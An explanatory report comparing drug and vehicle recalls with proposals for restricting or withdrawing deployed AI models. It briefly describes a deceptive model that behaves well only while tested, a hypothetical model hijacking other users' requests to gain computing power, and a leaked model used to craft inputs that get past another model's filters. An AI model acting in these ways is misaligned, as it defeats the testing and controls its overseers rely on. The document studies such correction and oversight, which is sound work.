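# Drug and vehicle recalls as precedents for correcting deployed AI models

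## What the IAPS report proposes and what it says about recalls

A product recall removes or repairs a product that has already reached its users. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees drug recalls, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle recalls. AI developers face a similar problem, because a model can pass its tests, go on sale, and prove dangerous months later, when other companies have already built products on it.

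*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, sets out how a developer could restrict a model after release. It uses "deployment correction" for any such restriction, from banning one user to shutting the model down. The report focuses on catastrophes, such as millions of deaths, though many of the tools would also work for smaller problems. It covers only hosted models, which run on servers controlled by the developer or a partner, who can cut or change access centrally.

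### Dangers that appear after release

Tests miss some dangers because methods for assessing models are new, the range of possible uses is too wide to cover, and some failures only occur when a model interacts with other software or a determined attacker. A deceptive model might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends.

Other dangers arise only after release. Users find ways to get more out of a finished model, for instance by connecting it to outside tools or by wrapping it in a program that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a danger created by a commercial decision about access, made long after testing had ended. In their example, an invented Company A raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover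 that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents are found hunting for American chip-making secrets. Company A restores the old limit for everyone except certain safety-critical customers, then lifts it again some months later, after tightening its tracking.

### Five kinds of correction

Company A's hourly limit is one of many tools. The IAPS report's taxonomy of these tools has five groups and draws heavily on earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues.

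| Kind of correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block an abusive account, or keep an allowlist: a list of approved users who keep access when others lose it |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Capability limits | Filter out text that resembles malware, or reduce the amount of text that the model can take into account at once |
| Use-case limits | Forbid high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars, or cut the model off from the web |
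| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, power off the machines that run it, or destroy it |

Developers can combine these. For example, they might let outside auditors continue to fine-tune a model (retrain it for a particular task) after everyone else has lost that access. Some corrections can also run automatically, which matters where harm is done in seconds, because a filter that needed a manager's approval would act too late.

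### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues arrange the work in four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

The developer makes most of the difficult choices during preparation, when it writes down which threats it is worried about, what evidence will trigger a response, and who may decide. In one hypothetical example, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer holds an emergency meeting, keeps access open for safety-critical customers through an allowlist, and moves everyone else back to the previous generation of the model, which is called a rollback. Who may decide matters as much as what triggers a response. In another hypothetical example, a model misbehaves overnight while the chief executive is asleep, and the head of the security team shuts it down without further permission because the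 plan allows it.

Monitoring then provides the evidence through repeated testing, automated screening of the model's inputs and outputs, user complaints and news reports. Staff have to sort real incidents from false alarms and harmless events such as authorised security tests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving the job to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock.

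Execution has two parts, containment and remediation. Containment stops the harm from spreading, and closing a single account may be enough. If that user has already circulated a pathogen design, it is too late to contain that incident, but wider restrictions can still prevent a repeat. Remediation means fixing the underlying fault, perhaps by retraining the model, and the developer must then check that the repair has not caused new faults. Recovery then covers the return to service, notices and refunds to customers, and a review of why the original threat analysis missed the problem.

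The IAPS report's Case 2 shows how the stages connect. Company C has sold access to Model C for six months. The model is more capable than any other available model, including at scientific research, and filters on its inputs and outputs have prevented misuse. Then the trained parameters of a rival's model leak. People use the leaked model to devise inputs that get past Company C's filters faster than the company can fix the filters, and Model C begins to give out dangerous information.

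Automated monitoring detects the rise in attacks around the time users start describing their successes on Twitter. The system ejects flagged users, but reports show that many attacks are going undetected, so the security team calls an emergency meeting. Company C considers keeping access for an allowlist of approved customers but decides against it because the leaked model could hack into their accounts. Instead, it withdraws Model C from everyone. The company gives safety-critical customers priority in switching to weaker systems or human operators. It also alerts government agencies and other developers, who discuss whether their own models need removal or rollback.

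Company C then obtains a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better detection systems. It tests those systems, possibly with outside experts to certify them, and restores service.

Model C became unsafe without changing, because another company's model leaked. To anticipate this, Company C's threat analysis would have had to cover its competitors' security as well as its own product. Nobody in the scenario corrects the leaked model, which goes on circulating. Company C acts at once, with no argument over lost revenue, though O'Brien and colleagues doubt that companies can be counted on to do this.

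### Recommendations and limits

O'Brien and colleagues recommend above all that developers keep control of access to their models, even when a partner company holds its own copy. Developers should also set thresholds and decision rights in advance and put a dedicated team in charge of them. Contracts should tell customers that corrections may happen. If a contract guarantees uptime, the share of time for which a service must work, without exceptions for emergencies, it puts pressure on the developer to switch a dangerous model back on. Customers in critical fields should have to maintain fallbacks. A model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure should face an extremely high bar for re-release, including extensive testing that ideally involves outsiders. Where no robust fix exists, the developer should consider alternatives such as decommissioning the model.

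None of this works for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. O'Brien and colleagues exclude them because restrictions on downloaded copies are largely unenforceable. In an appendix, they point to a partial remedy for large deployments, which mostly run on rented cloud computers. The cloud provider could switch those computers off, but copies on private machines would remain.

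The IAPS report also predicts commercial pressure against withdrawing a model. A withdrawal breaks customers' products and may send those customers to a less careful competitor. The pressure should grow as more businesses come to depend on a model. Microsoft took down its Tay chatbot and Meta took down Galactica within days of launch, before anyone had built much on them, so these cases are weak evidence of how a company would treat a model with thousands of dependent businesses. A developer in a hurry may also test a model less before release because it can be corrected later.

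### Where the ideas come from

The IAPS report takes its four stages from a 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also borrows from emergency shutdowns in nuclear power, trading halts on stock exchanges, and the cord that any worker can pull to stop a Toyota production line. It mentions recalls only briefly, almost entirely in footnotes, and does not analyze drug or vehicle recalls. The FDA appears only in a note on paused trials of COVID-19 vaccines, which were still being tested, and NHTSA does not appear at all.

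One footnote suggests that developers could look to the federal rules on recall notices for consumer products, insofar as a model counts as one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a notice ordered by the Consumer Product Safety Commission or a court must include the word "recall" in its heading. It must also describe the product and the hazard, give the approximate number of units, list known injuries and deaths, and explain what remedy consumers can get and how. The rules rank direct notice to consumers as the most effective kind. A developer could easily notify its own account holders, but it would have more trouble reaching people who use the model inside another company's app, perhaps without knowing it.

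The same part of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a company to report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect which could create a substantial risk of injury. If the company needs to investigate first, it should normally take no more than ten days. O'Brien and colleagues do not take up this duty. Under their framework, developers should alert the authorities, but there is no deadline for doing so.

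Two other footnotes cite studies of recalls and company reputation. Mafael, Raithel and Hock (2022) examined how the remedy offered affects customer satisfaction after a recall. Jovanovic (2020), in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, used recall records and stock-price reactions to estimate that reputation makes up 8.3 percent of a firm's value. In the paper's model, a recall lowers the firm's value and the price of its product, and both then rise steadily until the next defect. The recall records came from NHTSA, according to the paper's online appendix, so the report does cite work based on the agency's data.

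Jovanovic's result implies that fear of losing its reputation gives a firm a reason to build carefully, but also a reason to avoid announcing a recall. Jovanovic derives a policy that combines a tax on recalls with a steady subsidy, which would make defects costlier without simply taking money from the firm.

### The Senate hearing of July 2023

Another of the recall footnotes refers to a 25 July 2023 hearing before a subcommittee chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal. The hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains a fuller case for recalls than the IAPS report does.

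Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that any AI system that broke certain rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build a biological weapon, should have to leave the market. By his figures, start-ups pursuing human-level AI were receiving some $10 billion a month, about ten times the resources of the National Science Foundation. He argued that no government agency could match that with its own safety research, but that an "involuntary recall" would redirect the private money toward safety. The company could not sell the system again until it had demonstrated that the violation would never recur, and it might go out of business in the meantime. It would therefore have a strong incentive to understand how its systems work, or to redesign them until it did.

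Under that standard of proof, an involuntary recall amounts to a permanent ban on models of that kind if no developer can show that a model will never repeat the behaviour. Russell told the senators that the internal workings of large language models remain a mystery. He seems to have accepted the possibility of a permanent ban, since he said that the difficulty of preventing such behaviour was no excuse.

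Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wanted tests to catch dangers before release. But he thought the science of measuring them was immature, and he expected that at least once a model would pass and then turn out to be unsafe, so there had to be a way to recall or modify it. For Amodei, then, a recall is a backstop, and it would work best if companies used it quickly and without much drama. Russell, by contrast, thinks a recall has to threaten the company's survival. One procedure may not be able to serve both purposes, because a company that expects a recall to ruin it has a strong reason to keep quiet about a fault.

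That makes reporting duties important, and Blumenthal raised them. He pointed out that medicine and transport have public reporting requirements, whereas an AI company that discovered an alarming failure in 2023 had no obligation to tell anyone and nowhere to report it. All three witnesses, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, favoured a reporting requirement. Russell added that reporting would have to come before any involuntary recall.

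Blumenthal also complained that when he was a state attorney general, many consumers did nothing after a recall. He concluded that "there have to be teeth to it", meaning enforcement powers. But penalties on a manufacturer do not by themselves make owners respond to a notice. Hosted models largely avoid this problem because the developer can change the model for everybody at once. With open-weight models, the problem is worse than in an ordinary recall. As Amodei explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a company that controls its model can monitor it, alter it or revoke a user's access, but it can do none of these things if it has released the model without such control.

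### What it means to recall a model

The witnesses spoke of recalling AI systems without defining the term, and customers of a hosted model have nothing to send back. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* offers guidance derived from a 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. That paper defines a recall as any action that aims to stop people from using a faulty AI system, temporarily or permanently, and so avoid the harm it might cause. The guidance adapts an international standard for consumer product recalls and lists remote deactivation, patching, rollback and restrictions on user access as ways to recall software. Tartaro treats all of these as last resorts.

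On this definition a recall is narrower than a deployment correction. Banning one abusive customer is a correction, but the model stays in use and nobody has recalled it. Withdrawal is narrower again, since it takes the whole product off the market, as Company C did, while a recall may consist of a repair. (The FDA reserves its own term "market withdrawal" for minor violations.)

Rolling back to an earlier version keeps a service running, which appeals to a developer with many dependent customers, but it only helps if the earlier version lacks the fault. O'Brien and colleagues imagine the overnight shutdown of a model that had been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. The developer refuses to replace it with any earlier model until it knows whether those models could do the same.

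## How drug recalls work and what they suggest for AI models

Whether the FDA calls an action a recall depends on the law as well as on the danger. eCFR's *Title 21*, the online text of the agency's regulations, defines a recall as a company's removal or correction of a marketed product that the FDA considers illegal and would take legal action over. The FDA calls a removal a market withdrawal if the violation is minor or there is no violation. A correction can be a repair, a new label or extra monitoring of patients, and the product can stay where it is.

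By these definitions, patching a dangerous model would be a correction. But if the model had broken no rule, even taking it off the market would count only as a market withdrawal, however dangerous it was, so a recall system of this kind needs product rules to enforce.

### From a reported fault to a closed recall

A drug recall usually starts inside the company, perhaps after a pharmacist's complaint or a failed laboratory test. In its recall regulations, *21 CFR Part 7*, the FDA asks the company to notify the agency immediately, explain what went wrong, assess the risk, estimate how much of the product is still in circulation and propose a plan for dealing with it. The company can start the recall before the FDA has reviewed any of this.

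A committee of FDA scientists then does a health hazard evaluation. The committee considers whether anyone has already been hurt, which patients are most at risk, how serious the harm would be and how likely it is. The FDA uses this evaluation to put the recall in one of three classes.

| Class | Danger | How far the recall generally reaches |
|---|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health, or death | Patients and other users |
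| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Pharmacies and other retailers |
| III | Harm is unlikely | Wholesalers |

The last column comes from the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* and is only a rule of thumb, because staff decide case by case how far each recall extends.

The manual's deadlines are short. Once the company has supplied the facts, the local FDA office has five working days to send headquarters a full recommendation. The committee then has two working days, and the classification normally follows within two more. If reports of injuries keep arriving, the committee must meet at least every two weeks to reconsider. But the company can delay the recommendation by supplying the facts slowly, and the committee can ask for more information. In *Thyroid medication recall upgraded to FDA's highest risk level*, Miller (2026) reported that a drugmaker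 recalled a thyroid drug in August 2026 because it might be too strong. The FDA did not raise the recall to Class I until September.

The company follows a recall strategy that sets how far down the supply chain the recall goes, whether to warn the public, and how thoroughly to check that the message arrived. The company has to consider how easily people can identify the product, whether they would notice the fault themselves, and whether patients can still get an essential drug. Public warnings are for urgent cases in which nothing else seems likely to stop people using the product. Otherwise the company writes to its direct customers, who pass the notice on to theirs. The letter should include an easy way to reply, such as a prepaid postcard.

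The company then runs effectiveness checks, contacting recipients to find out whether they received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the level of the check, it contacts every recipient (Level A), more than 10 percent but not all (Level B), 10 percent (Level C), 2 percent (Level D), or none (Level E). The FDA can also run its own audit checks.

Every two to four weeks, the company reports to the FDA how many recipients have responded and how much of the product it has accounted for. The FDA closes the recall when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove the product and has probably succeeded. The regulations do not require the company to recover a set percentage, so a recall can end while people still have some of the tablets at home.

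The developer of a hosted model could skip much of this, because it can cut off every account at once. But people who use the model through another company's app, like patients in a drug recall, depend on an intermediary, and they will learn why the app has stopped working only if that company tells them.

Part 7 also advises companies that have not yet had a recall to keep a written plan, mark products with codes that identify each lot, and keep distribution records for longer than anyone is likely to use the product. The equivalent for a model would be a record of which version served which customer, and when. This record would matter even after a complete shutdown, because a model's output remains after the model is gone. If a faulty model had written insecure code for three months, someone would still have to tell its customers to check that code.

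### Who can order a drug off the market

Most drug recalls are formally voluntary, and the FDA cannot order a recall of an ordinary drug, such as a blood-pressure tablet. The FDA's manual lists the products whose recall the agency can order under various statutes: food, medical devices, tobacco, human tissue, biological products (such as vaccines) and controlled substances (such as opioids). NHTSA, by contrast, can order a vehicle recall.

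The FDA's lack of authority to order drug recalls surprises people, including legislators. On the day Representative Rosa DeLauro introduced a bill to grant this authority, *House Bill Seeks to Add Mandatory Drug Recall Authority to FDA's Arsenal* (Brennan, 2017) reported that the FDA had confirmed it did not have it. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *FDA official laments to Congress that drug recall decisions rely on foreign labs*, the head of the FDA's drug centre, Patrizia Cavazzoni, later told a House hearing the same thing. She was answering a congressman's question about contaminated eye drops that had blinded people.

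Congress has not closed the gap. In March 2026, Representative Maxine Dexter introduced the *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026* in the U.S. House. The bill would extend the existing power over controlled substances to all drugs by replacing "controlled substance" with "drug" throughout the provision. It went to committee the same day, and Congress Docket's page on the bill (2026) lists no action since. The law firm Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026), which summarizes the FDA bills that had moved forward by early August, does not mention it.

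The power that Dexter wants to extend works in two steps. If a controlled substance has a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm, the FDA can give companies and pharmacists a chance to consult the agency, then order them to stop distributing it immediately. It can later amend the order to require a recall. The same sequence would suit a hosted model, because a pause in access is quick and easy to reverse. A regulator could impose a pause first, then hear arguments about permanent withdrawal.

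For other drugs, the FDA has to apply pressure. Staff may tell a company that its product breaks the law and recommend a recall. If the company then acts, the recall still counts as the company's own initiative. If it refuses, the FDA can make a formal request, which an associate commissioner has to approve. By that stage the agency generally has enough evidence to ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. It also drafts two public statements in advance, one announcing that the company has started a recall and the other that it has refused.

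The FDA has another source of leverage in its control over which drugs go on sale. AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, brought together experts on drugs and AI to discuss whether AI needs an agency like the FDA. Its report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), attributes most of the agency's strength to this control. A drug company will need the FDA's approval for its next product, so it has a reason to cooperate over the current one. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that new drugs earn more than old ones, partly because of patents. Even a very profitable company therefore wants to stay on good terms with the agency.

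AI Now Institute argues that once a drug is on sale, the FDA has much less power and a worse record of using it. The main text of its report gives no recall figures to support this. Carpenter and Ezell cite some evidence about a different duty, the studies that companies promise to carry out after approval. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

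If AI Now is right about why companies agree to drug recalls, a government that copied only the recall procedure could ask AI developers to recall a model, but they would lack the main reason drug companies have to agree. The government could still publicize the problem or threaten to go to court, but a court could act only if the developer had broken a law.

### A bad batch and a bad drug

A drug recall can address two different problems. In one, a batch is faulty but the drug itself is fine. In July 2018 the FDA announced recalls of some versions of valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because they contained NDMA, an impurity that probably causes cancer in humans. The active ingredient came from a Chinese manufacturer, Zhejiang Huahai, which supplied several drug companies. The FDA suspected that a change in how the factory made the ingredient had produced the NDMA.

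Valsartan from unaffected suppliers was as safe as before and stayed on sale. The FDA told patients to keep taking their tablets until they had a replacement, because untreated high blood pressure was the more immediate danger. It estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the contaminated drug every day for four years, there would be about one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. More recalls followed as testing found similar impurities in other products.

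Alosetron, sold as Lotronex, was itself dangerous. The FDA approved it in February 2000 for women with irritable bowel syndrome whose main symptom was diarrhoea. Trials before approval had found a few cases of ischaemic colitis, in which part of the bowel loses its blood supply. More cases followed after the drug went on sale, along with severe constipation, and in August the FDA announced stronger warnings and a written guide for patients. By November it had reviewed 70 serious cases, 49 of ischaemic colitis and 21 of severe constipation. Some patients had needed surgery and at least three had died. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, withdrew the drug on 28 November 2000.

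There was no clean batch of alosetron to switch to. Some patients had found nothing else that worked, however, and many of them asked for the drug back. In June 2002 the FDA let it return under restrictions:

- Only women with severe symptoms could take it, and only if conventional treatment had failed.
- They started on half the previous daily dose.
- Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme and attest that they could recognise and treat the complications.
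- Doctor and patient both signed an agreement that set out the risks.
- Pharmacists could fill a prescription only if it carried a special sticker.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require restricted-use programmes like this one, now known as risk evaluation and mitigation strategies.

A flaw in a model's weights (its trained parameters) is much more like the alosetron problem, because every copy of the model has the same weights and therefore the same flaw. Rolling back to an earlier version is closer to moving patients onto an older drug than to giving them a clean batch. The older drug may work less well and has side effects of its own.

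Withdrawal followed by a restricted return is therefore a better precedent for AI than the valsartan recalls. The enrolled doctors resemble the approved customers on an allowlist, and the lower dose resembles a cap on the number of prompts. O'Brien and colleagues want a very high bar for re-releasing a dangerous model. Alosetron's return suggests an intermediate option, in which the product comes back only for a much smaller group, chosen because they have the most to gain and no good substitute.

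Doctors who prescribed alosetron had a professional duty to their patients, a safeguard that an allowlist lacks. A company joins an allowlist because it wants to use the model, and AI Now Institute notes that AI has no comparable profession whose members must put someone else's interests first. The developer itself would have to monitor how its approved customers use the model.

Some AI faults do look like the valsartan case. If a developer sets up its safety filters wrongly on one cloud service, it can fix them there and leave the model running everywhere else. A contaminated dataset that several developers had used for training would be even closer, because one bad ingredient would have ended up in many products. Someone would then have to identify those products, which drug companies can do because they record lots and suppliers. In 2024 the AI Now Institute found that it was hard to trace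 the components of an AI system, or even to find out where such systems were in use.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The FDA could bring alosetron back because it could specify who should take it and what the risk was. The drug had an approved use, and trials had compared women who took it with women who did not. According to its later label, about 2 in 1,000 women who took it developed ischaemic colitis within three months. A doctor could weigh that figure against the severity of a patient's symptoms.

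The FDA also collects reports of harm. Manufacturers must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. These reports cannot give a rate of harm on their own, because many reactions go unreported and the reports do not show how many people took the drug safely. The FDA therefore searches electronic health records for patterns as well, which the AI Now Institute calls active surveillance. Carpenter and Ezell note that a US government advisory committee has proposed a similar reporting system for AI.

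Reports about a general-purpose model would be harder to interpret than reports about a drug, because the model has no list of approved uses to judge them against. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA has not approved, but somebody has measured its benefits and harms for at least one use. The AI Now Institute concludes that FDA-style regulation fits particular applications of AI better than the underlying models, whose full range of uses nobody knows in advance. For the models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

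Carpenter and Ezell, two Harvard researchers, have similar doubts because the FDA can rely on conditions that may not hold for AI. The FDA regulates an identifiable molecule, so it can pool the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug. Customers can retrain an AI model or build it into other software, so after an accident it may be unclear which other versions share the fault. The FDA also has a good idea of which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have well-established ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list all the possible harms of the most advanced AI models, and they consider it an open question whether anyone can assign probabilities to them. They think better testing and a more settled industry could remove some of these obstacles.

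For now, this makes the health hazard evaluation difficult to copy. Class I requires a reasonable probability of serious harm, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a particular model will help someone build a biological weapon. The committee first asks whether anyone has already been hurt, which makes sense for a drug that injures patients one at a time, but waiting for injuries would defeat the purpose for the catastrophes that concern O'Brien and colleagues. An AI version of the three classes would probably have to rely on what a model can do in tests and how easily people can get around its safeguards.

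Notices are also less useful when the person at risk is not the user. A patient who hears about a drug recall can stop taking the tablets. The AI Now Institute points out that organisations often use AI on other people, such as job applicants, who may not know it is being used and cannot opt out. Telling the employer about a fault does not help an applicant the model has already rejected, unless the employer has to reopen the decision.

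AI Now's preference for regulating applications would solve part of the problem. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first has a definite purpose, and a hospital can compare its results with those of nurses. If the system did badly, a regulator could withdraw it from hospitals while the same model was still used to write software elsewhere. But withdrawing one application would not be enough if the model gave weapons advice to anyone who worded the request cleverly enough. Every application that passed such requests to the model would have the same danger, so the model itself would have to be corrected.

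## How vehicle recalls work and what software recalls show

The U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022) chapter, usually called the Safety Act, requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in a vehicle to notify NHTSA and the owners and to provide a free remedy. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, a power the FDA lacks for ordinary drugs.

### From a complaint to a recall order

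Under the Act, a defect requires a recall if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident. NHTSA does not have to explain the cause of the defect. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that the agency could rely on a part's performance record alone, by showing a significant number of failures. Failures from foreseeable misuse also count. A similar rule would suit AI models, because developers often cannot trace a harmful answer to a cause inside the model.

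Owners send complaints to NHTSA, and anyone can petition it for an investigation. In September 2026, a petitioner sent the agency three links to videos and alleged that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding through school zones. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later, according to its *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) also requires manufacturers to supply early warning data. Every quarter, the larger ones report claims of death, injury and property damage, along with numbers of complaints and warranty claims.

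If the evidence looks serious, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation to find out how common the problem is. It may then move to an engineering analysis, in which it runs its own tests and compares the vehicle with competing models. After that, it can ask the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer disagrees, the agency publishes an initial decision that the defect exists, hears arguments from the company and the public, and issues a final decision ordering the recall. Companies usually agree to a recall long before the final decision.

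A manufacturer that has decided its vehicles have a safety defect must then do the following:

- It reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days, under NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020).
- It writes to owners within 60 days of that report, describing the defect, the danger and how to get the remedy. If the remedy is not ready, it sends an interim warning.
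- It repairs the vehicle, replaces it, or refunds the price minus depreciation. This is free unless the vehicle was first sold more than 15 years earlier.
- It reports to NHTSA every quarter on how many vehicles it has repaired, and then once a year for three more years.

A manufacturer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $21,000 per violation, capped at $105 million for a related series of violations. The government has since raised both limits for inflation.

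### How many vehicles get the repair

Official estimates from the 2010s suggested that between a quarter and a third of recalled vehicles were never repaired. The completion rate depends heavily on whether the owner has to act. Three Tesla recalls show the difference, with figures from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* and *Recall Quarterly Report 25V170* (all 2026).

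| Fault | Remedy | Vehicles recalled | Vehicles repaired | Completion rate | Left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls too weak to prevent misuse | Over-the-air update | 2,031,220 | 2,007,492 (end of 2025) | 98.8% | 23,728 |
| Software may not detect an unlatched hood | Over-the-air update | 1,849,638 | 1,836,632 (mid-2026) | 99.3% | 13,006 |
| Exterior trim panel can come off | Visit to a service centre | 46,096 | 21,190 (March 2026) | 46.0% | 24,906 |

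The trim panel recall was about 44 times smaller than the Autopilot recall, yet it left more vehicles unrepaired. It had been running for only about six months when the repairs were counted, so its completion rate should rise, but repairs were already slowing, from 5,205 in one quarter to 4,085 in the next. The owners of the unrepaired vehicles are the ones Blumenthal complained about, who get the notice and do nothing. Most of them would not need to act if the repair were an over-the-air update.

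### General Motors and the ignition switch

A recall starts only after somebody decides that there is a safety defect, and General Motors (GM) took about ten years to decide that there was one in the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. The switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. The airbags would then not inflate in a crash.

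GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2004 and turned down a fix the next year, partly because of its cost. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM later hired to investigate, found that the engineers had classed stalling as a customer inconvenience because they did not realise it disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, and GM's investigators then struggled to work out why only older cars kept failing. An NHTSA official proposed an investigation in 2007, but a review panel at the agency saw no clear trend in the data. Finally, an engineer working for the family of a woman killed in 2010 took old and new switches apart and found the difference.

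GM began the recall in February 2014, and it grew to about 2.6 million vehicles. The company initially linked 13 deaths to the switch. A compensation fund financed by GM eventually accepted 124 death claims.

In May 2014 GM paid NHTSA $35 million, the maximum civil penalty at the time. GM's 2013 revenue was about $155 billion, so the penalty equaled roughly two hours of revenue. In 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a criminal case, and admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect from the spring of 2012 until the recall, a delay of nearly two years. The report had been due within five working days. Later that year Congress raised the maximum civil penalty to $105 million.

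The five-day deadline is weak because it starts only when the company decides that a defect exists, so a company that never decides this can argue that the deadline never started. The 24-hour rule for consumer products is stricter because it starts when the company has the evidence. A reporting deadline for AI developers would need to start there too, since an engineer can easily log a dangerous answer as a quality problem. AI developers could also repeat the problem of the unchanged part number. If a developer fixes a hosted model without changing its name or version number, outsiders who compare incidents from before and after the fix will not know that they involve different products.

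### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Recall law already applies to deployed AI when the AI drives a car. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. It can control the car for long stretches, but the driver has to watch the road throughout.

NHTSA began investigating in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. By August 2023 it had reviewed 956 crashes, many of which it excluded because the other driver was at fault, the evidence was unclear or Autopilot had not been fully on. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how investigators tested whether the drivers had been paying attention. For 109 crashes, they could work out when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard. In 59 of these, it was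 visible for at least five seconds before impact. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

Tesla filed a recall of about two million vehicles on 12 December 2023. The over-the-air remedy had five parts:

- Larger warnings, placed higher on the screen of some models
- Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway
- Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on
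- A one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- An optional way to turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, so that drivers would be less confused about whether the car was steering

Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) reports 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. The agency's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), describes its other concerns. When its engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The one-pull setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the new attention checks after the recall and had sent out other safety updates without including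 them in the recall.

Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, questioned in Fortune (2024) how a feature that drivers had to switch on could count as a remedy. He also doubted that Tesla had done much analysis to show the changes would improve safety.

Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the remedy failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how far those cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA therefore asked for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes each change would prevent and, if so, how.

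The inquiry appears to have still been open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. By then NHTSA was also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the agency had moved that investigation to an engineering analysis in March and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

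### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo owns all of its driverless taxis, so it has no other owners to notify and can update the whole fleet itself.

On 17 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation in response to a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. The car had stopped for a school bus and then driven around it, past its extended stop arm, while children were getting off. NHTSA judged in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

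Waymo's engineers found a cause that month. The company's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces it to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was blocking the bus, and drive on. Testing each feature separately might not have revealed this, because the older feature had not caused the problem before the release.

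Waymo sent the fix to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided on 2 December to hold a recall, and the completion rate was already 100 percent when it filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. Tanya Topka, head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix, and whether it planned to file a recall for it. Waymo announced the recall but refused to suspend service around schools because it believed its updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

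The violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put Austin's count at 24 by mid-January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, described one of the new cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out.

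Waymo's patch may have worked as intended that morning. It was meant to stop the software from putting other vehicles' progress ahead of the bus's signals, and the car passed the bus for a different reason. Austin wanted the behaviour to stop regardless of the cause, but Waymo had fixed only one cause.

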